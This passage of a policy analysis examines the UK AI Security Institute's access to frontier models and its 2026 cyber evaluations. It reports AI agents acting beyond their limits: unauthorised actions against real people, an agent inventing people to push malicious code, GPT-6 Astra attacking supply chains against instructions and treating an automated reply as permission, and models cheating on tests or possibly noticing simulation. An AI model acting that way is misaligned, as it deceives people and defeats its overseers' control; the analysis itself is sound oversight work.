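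Burnham did not take up the proposal when he gave evidence to senior MPs on 30 November. He called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and planned to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. The statement promises to pass the cyber bill but does not mention a frontier AI bill.

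### What a duty would have changed

The main argument for a legal duty is that a company can withdraw voluntary access, delay it or decide what to show, and all three have happened. Supporters can also point to how much models have improved. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, concedes that Labour's original case relied heavily on abilities that models might one day have, but argues that it no longer does.

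A duty to provide each major model before release would have helped most in 2024. With a legal deadline, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced consequences for letting talks run past it. MPs would not have had to ask ministers to name the companies that refused, because a regulator could have acted against those companies.

The duty would also have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only if Parliament had defined "release" carefully. If the law had let developers define it, Google could have continued to treat an "experimental" version as less than a launch.

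Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, so a duty triggered by release in Britain would not have applied to it. To cover the model, Parliament would have had to demand access to models that a foreign company was not offering to British customers. Britain has an interest in such models because an agent running in one country can attack computers in another, but this broader duty would be much harder to enforce.

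### Whether companies would cooperate less

Opponents of compulsory access worry that companies would provide only what the law required. The 2025 safeguard tests support this concern, because OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily shared unfinished defences and internal details with AISI. A law could list some of this material, but it could not easily make engineers volunteer awkward details that nobody had thought to ask for. A company that feared a fine or a ban might also have its lawyers check every exchange.

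The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's plan for a separate regulator partly addresses this, because AISI would remain the technical adviser while another body gave the orders. But under the plan, as described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, AISI's evidence would also help ministers decide which risks to accept. Developers would know that a weakness they showed AISI could soon become a reason to restrict their product.

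But the record does not show that companies need complete freedom to cooperate. AISI expected legislation to help it work with more companies, and a law could settle the questions developers raised in 2024 about the length and consequences of tests. The best compromise would be a law that sets a minimum, covering the model, the versions needed for testing and the time allowed, and leaves deeper work to voluntary agreement.

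### The reach of British law

The government's main objection to stronger powers has been that they would not work abroad. In September 2026 it rejected a proposed "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). This is a good reason to doubt that a British ban would remove a worldwide danger, but a weaker reason to oppose a duty to give access, because officials could use what they learned to prepare hospitals, banks and government systems even if the model stayed in use everywhere else.

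OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have British offices and customers, so a British court could fine them or restrict their sales, but it could not seize a model held on servers in America. Britain's main leverage would be access to its market, and a developer could respond by launching models there late or not at all.

The voluntary period was not a real test of that fear, because a company in a hurry could release its model without waiting for AISI and so had no reason to keep it from British customers. A legal time limit on testing would give companies less reason to launch late. British customers can also lose access to American models without any British law, as they did under the American export restrictions of June 2026.

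The White House's request in September is the most serious problem for the plan. Under a British duty, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to disregard their own government or keep Claude Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models off the British market. They might have used the law to argue for an exemption, but Donald Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" and could have taken a British demand as a provocation. Lobbying restored access within three weeks of the models' release, probably faster than a regulator could have won a contested case. But Narayan admitted that Washington could change its mind again.

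A duty that began only when a model was ready for release would come late, even if it worked perfectly. In a letter published on 30 November, AISI's leaders warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress "may only become available once it is already under way" (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). Kyle's earlier idea, that companies should report their plans before training a powerful model, would have given officials more warning than the right to test a finished one.

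## What British officials learned and what they were not told

Between 2023 and 2026, AISI learned a great deal about what frontier models could do and how well their safeguards worked. There is far less evidence that it learned about the companies' plans. A legal duty to submit finished models would have made AISI's access more dependable, but would mainly have secured the kind of information officials were already getting.

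### Eight kinds of information

In the table below, "measured" means AISI tested or studied something itself, and "told" means a company supplied the information. "Not known" means only that there is no public evidence. Companies may have told officials much more in confidence, for example in AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025.

| Kind of information | How officials got it | Best public evidence |
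|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of released models | Measured | Regular tests of public models since 2024 |
| Capabilities before release | Measured for some models, and told in part | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's promised report on Opus 4 |
| Strength of safeguards | Measured, and told how the safeguards worked | AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 |
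| How people use models | Measured from surveys and public data; not known to have had customer records | AISI's surveys and its study of agents' tools; Anthropic's published Economic Index |
| Training compute | Not known for most commercial models | AISI's use of outside estimates in a published chart |
| Unreleased models and their use inside the company | Measured for some models close to release; otherwise mostly not known | Tests in a simulated AI company; attacks on companies' internal monitors |
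| Release dates | Probably told shortly before a launch; longer plans not known | AISI's tests before release |
| The developer's expectations of progress | Not known | Google DeepMind's promise to discuss "indicators", with no published result |

Companies have the best evidence of how people use AI because they can study their customers' conversations, so AISI had to find substitutes. In one survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. To find out what people were asking AI agents to do, AISI also studied 177,000 tools that agents can use, and published the results in spring 2026. Officials could not learn from either method how many of a company's customers had asked for help with a weapon, which the company might be able to count.

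The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses models for testing partly by their training compute. Yet in a chart comparing how persuasive different models were, it used estimates from Epoch AI, an independent research group, for commercial models "where true scale is unknown". The researchers may not have had the real figures, or may not have been allowed to print them, so the chart is weak evidence of what AISI as a whole knew.

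AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research gave officials a partial view of how companies use AI internally. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested. The tests simulated an AI company, so they showed how a model might behave as a coding assistant there, but not how many Anthropic staff gave it such work or how closely they checked the results.

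AISI came closer to studying companies' internal use of their models in July 2026, when it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. It must have learned something about how those companies supervise their own models. But the work concerned a safeguard, and officials would not have learned from it which models a company was training or how much of the company's research its models were doing.

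AISI also had to ask others about the pace of progress. In 2024 it paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about when AI might automate their work, and it later published lessons from interviews with experts about the remaining obstacles to automating most intellectual work. Such interviews are useful, but developers have better evidence from their latest training runs. When AISI was testing a model before release, it probably knew the approximate launch date.

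### From 16 models to the Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI reported testing 16 models in its first year, to November 2024, and more than 30 by December 2025. These totals don't show how many it tested before release or how thoroughly.

For most of that time, very little of the work was public. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. A developer could therefore know more about AISI's findings on its model than any MP outside the government did.

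AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025 and draws on several kinds of test:

- sets of questions and hacking challenges that a computer marks automatically
- longer written tasks, such as instructions for a laboratory experiment
- simulated environments in which an AI agent has to complete a series of steps
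- attempts by experts to get round a model's safeguards
- studies of human volunteers, to measure how much a model helps or influences them

AISI repeated each task ten times in most of the model tests and averaged the results. Its main findings were about how quickly the scores had changed.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
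| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | About 40% below the experts, 2022 | About 60% above, 2025 |
| Eleven simplified tasks related to self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60% for two models, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over seven hours, for a model released six months later |

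The length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter.

A model that scores well on written questions may not be able to help someone in a laboratory, so AISI also studied people using models. The odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, which indicates a clear benefit of uncertain size.

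The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small loop of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order. On the individual steps of self-replication, models did well on early ones, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse on later ones. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had deliberately underperformed and found none, though it warned that its methods might miss some cases.

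AISI did not name any model or developer in its charts because, it wrote, it wanted to show general trends rather than compare companies. It plotted each model by its first release date, even when it had tested a later version, which could make progress look slower than it was. Readers can't tell which points came from unreleased models, or whether Meta and xAI are included.

Omitting model names does little harm when AISI is reporting general trends, such as models getting better at hacking, but it matters much more for safeguards. AISI found that some recent systems failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could discover, while others took experts many hours to break. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

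Customers could not tell which companies had made that effort, just as they could not identify the unnamed models of May 2024. AISI had a strong reason for caution while a flaw remained open, because naming a badly protected product might direct criminals to it. That reason is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw.

AISI kept some models anonymous but named others. Three weeks before the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it published findings about Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have agreed to be named when other companies did not, but AISI has not said so.

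### Which findings needed the companies' help

AISI could have produced much of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* without special access. Its surveys of voters and of people who use AI for emotional support needed no permission from a developer. It used other organisations' data to estimate the gap between commercial and openly available models. Any paying customer could have run the ordinary software tests.

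AISI's advantage in producing these findings was its expertise and money. It had private question sets, specialists in biology and hacking, and enough staff to run studies of thousands of people. A university with the same resources could have done much of the work.

Special access mattered most for testing dangerous requests, which public models are trained to refuse. AISI reported that the answers it obtained through jailbreaks were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. That comparison would usually require a helpful-only version of a commercial model.

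AISI needed permission to test any commercial model before release. In an appendix, it said that developers gave it API access to versions of their models, in some cases before release or with different safeguards from the public version. AISI had asked for fine-tuning access in 2024, but more than a year later it often still could not fine-tune models, so it might have underestimated what some of them could do.

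Early access is useful mainly when officials need to know whether the next model is much more dangerous than the last while they still have time to act. It adds little to a three-year trend, because testing a model a month before release gives almost the same data point as testing it a month after.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It needed no access agreement to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and could have altered them as it liked. In 2026 it found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to AISI, the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The government can use these figures to estimate how soon after it finds a dangerous ability in a closed model a similar one will become freely available.

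AISI cautioned that the shorter delay did not predict whether open models would soon match the large improvements it had seen in the closed models of spring 2026. The estimate depends as much on the closed models as on the open ones. If officials saw a closed model only after its release, they would lose some of the warning the comparison is meant to give.

### What Parliament was allowed to know

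In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their public release. Narayan answered on 14 January that, because of commercial and security sensitivities, the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or had access to. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

AISI had already published part of the answer about Anthropic. Its work on the early version of Opus 4.5 had been on its website since 26 November, seven weeks earlier, and Narayan could have referred the MP to it without disclosing anything new. No comparable information was public about xAI or Meta, so his refusal left Parliament unable to tell whether AISI had ever seen one of their models before release.

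Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to refuse questions about models already on sale, as it was when MPs asked similar questions in 2024. But the refusal protected any company that had turned AISI down, which may have helped AISI keep that company's goodwill.

But public criticism was one of the few penalties available. A company that ignored AISI broke no law and, under this policy, could expect ministers to keep quiet about it. Ministers also gave companies no credit for cooperating, unless the company or AISI announced it. The policy therefore protected AISI's relations with individual companies but weakened the pressure on all of them.

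The security reason is better, but it applies to different information. Officials have good grounds to hide a working jailbreak, the questions in a private test or the details of a biological finding. An enemy would probably gain little from knowing that AISI had tested a certain model in October. Knowing that AISI had not tested a model might be slightly more useful, since it could suggest that nobody in government knew the model's weaknesses.

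Ministers could have published an annual list of the released models that AISI had tested beforehand, leaving out any with a specific security problem. They could also have briefed a committee of MPs in confidence about refusals. Either would have let Parliament judge whether the voluntary system was working, without showing anyone how to attack a model.

AISI became more open during 2026. It published named results, some of them unfavourable, for several new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This gave MPs much better information about the models AISI chose to write about. They still could not calculate what share of important models it had tested before release, because that requires a list of those it had not tested.

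### The 2026 evaluations

AISI had deeper access in 2026 than it described in 2024, but that access was less reliable than its published results suggest. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared in April, soon after Anthropic announced the model on the 7th. AISI later described the work as pre-deployment testing, but it did not publish the agreement behind it or say how long it had for testing.

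Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

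The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that the success rate on The Last Ones had doubled to six in ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, after the first version had failed to complete it. Officials could not have learned this from a single test before the announcement. AISI benefits from continuing access because a model can improve considerably without changing its name.

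OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts that spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains extended beyond one family of models. AISI could reach that conclusion because it worked with more than one developer.

By the summer, AISI was testing models with some of their main protections off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, as a "trusted testing partner", it could disable the filters that developers use to block hacking. It also gave the models access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it. In July, agents in one of these tests began taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

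AISI found the 19 actions in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human reviewer refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The incident gave officials some of the most important information they are known to have obtained. It showed that a model could deceive real people in pursuit of a goal without being told to. It also showed that AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the rules, and that AISI had no system monitoring the tests as they ran. A developer could reasonably cite these failings when deciding how much access to give.

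AISI tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates to 3 September. This time AISI used a simulation of the internet. OpenAI's hacking filters were again off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

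Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra sometimes attacked even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to a list of local systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a human.

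These figures are uncertain mainly because Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and changed its behaviour. AISI thought the model might try the same thing in the real world, although OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to prevent it. AISI had also reported in July that it found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Officials were finding it harder to know what a score meant, even when a developer cooperated fully.

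AISI published its findings on Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release. By then the White House had reportedly asked for American authorities to test new models first, so OpenAI's cooperation over Astra did not guarantee AISI access to later models.

Access had resumed by the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. TRT Haber reported that OpenAI had confirmed AISI tested an earlier version before the launch (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, in Turkish). In the 2026 cases, access continued after a serious accident at AISI and was then interrupted by a decision in another country.

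### Effects on forecasts and policy

AISI's tests changed its estimates. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, the figure it published in December. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. It published the new figure in May, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the faster trend too.

The new estimate has weaknesses. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the best models succeeded at nearly every task in the set. But the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI revised the figure before it reported on either Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so the revision may not have depended on early access to them.

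AISI made a worse forecast about Zero Energy, a simulated company network it spent five months building. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the fastest cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra also broke in on every run it completed.

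The most direct evidence of the limits of what officials knew comes from Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, who told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Officials had tested OpenAI's models for two years and had permission to remove the filters, yet they misjudged how soon a model would reach this level. OpenAI might not have predicted it either, since it had never seen the test. But if the company had told AISI how quickly its unreleased models were improving, AISI might have built a harder test or made a more cautious forecast.

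The result did not show that AI can break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was responding to the attack, one important Windows defence was off, and a network fault let the models skip part of the intended route. The models' own safeguards were also off.

Outside AISI, the tests most clearly affected official advice. After the Mythos Preview test in April, the government wrote to businesses about the risk. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer networks, told organisations to reassess their defences. It warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that its recommendations included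 taking old systems offline and dealing with vulnerabilities within hours.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that none of this advice was new and that only its urgency had changed. The effect is modest, but a security manager asking for money can now cite a government test from the same week. The warning also illustrates the purpose of early access, since officials could not have prepared it so soon after the model's launch if they had waited for the public version.

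AISI also changed its own procedures after the July incident. It stopped allowing internet access by default in hacking tests and began building monitoring that could stop an agent during a test. A test led directly to these government decisions, though they concerned the safety of AISI's work more than national policy.

An effect on legislation is much harder to find. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that its evaluations gave governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". The government did not use the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published a year later, for that purpose. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. The promised frontier AI bill was repeatedly delayed while models' scores on AISI's tests rose, and the reported reasons were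 relations with Washington and a dispute over copyright.

The Zero Energy result may have influenced Andy Burnham's statement of 30 November on keeping AI under human control. He made the statement the day before AISI published the result, and TRT Haber reports that he had already received it. But a large cyber-attack that used AI had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which would have given any prime minister a reason to speak. Either way, the statement left testing dependent on the companies' consent.
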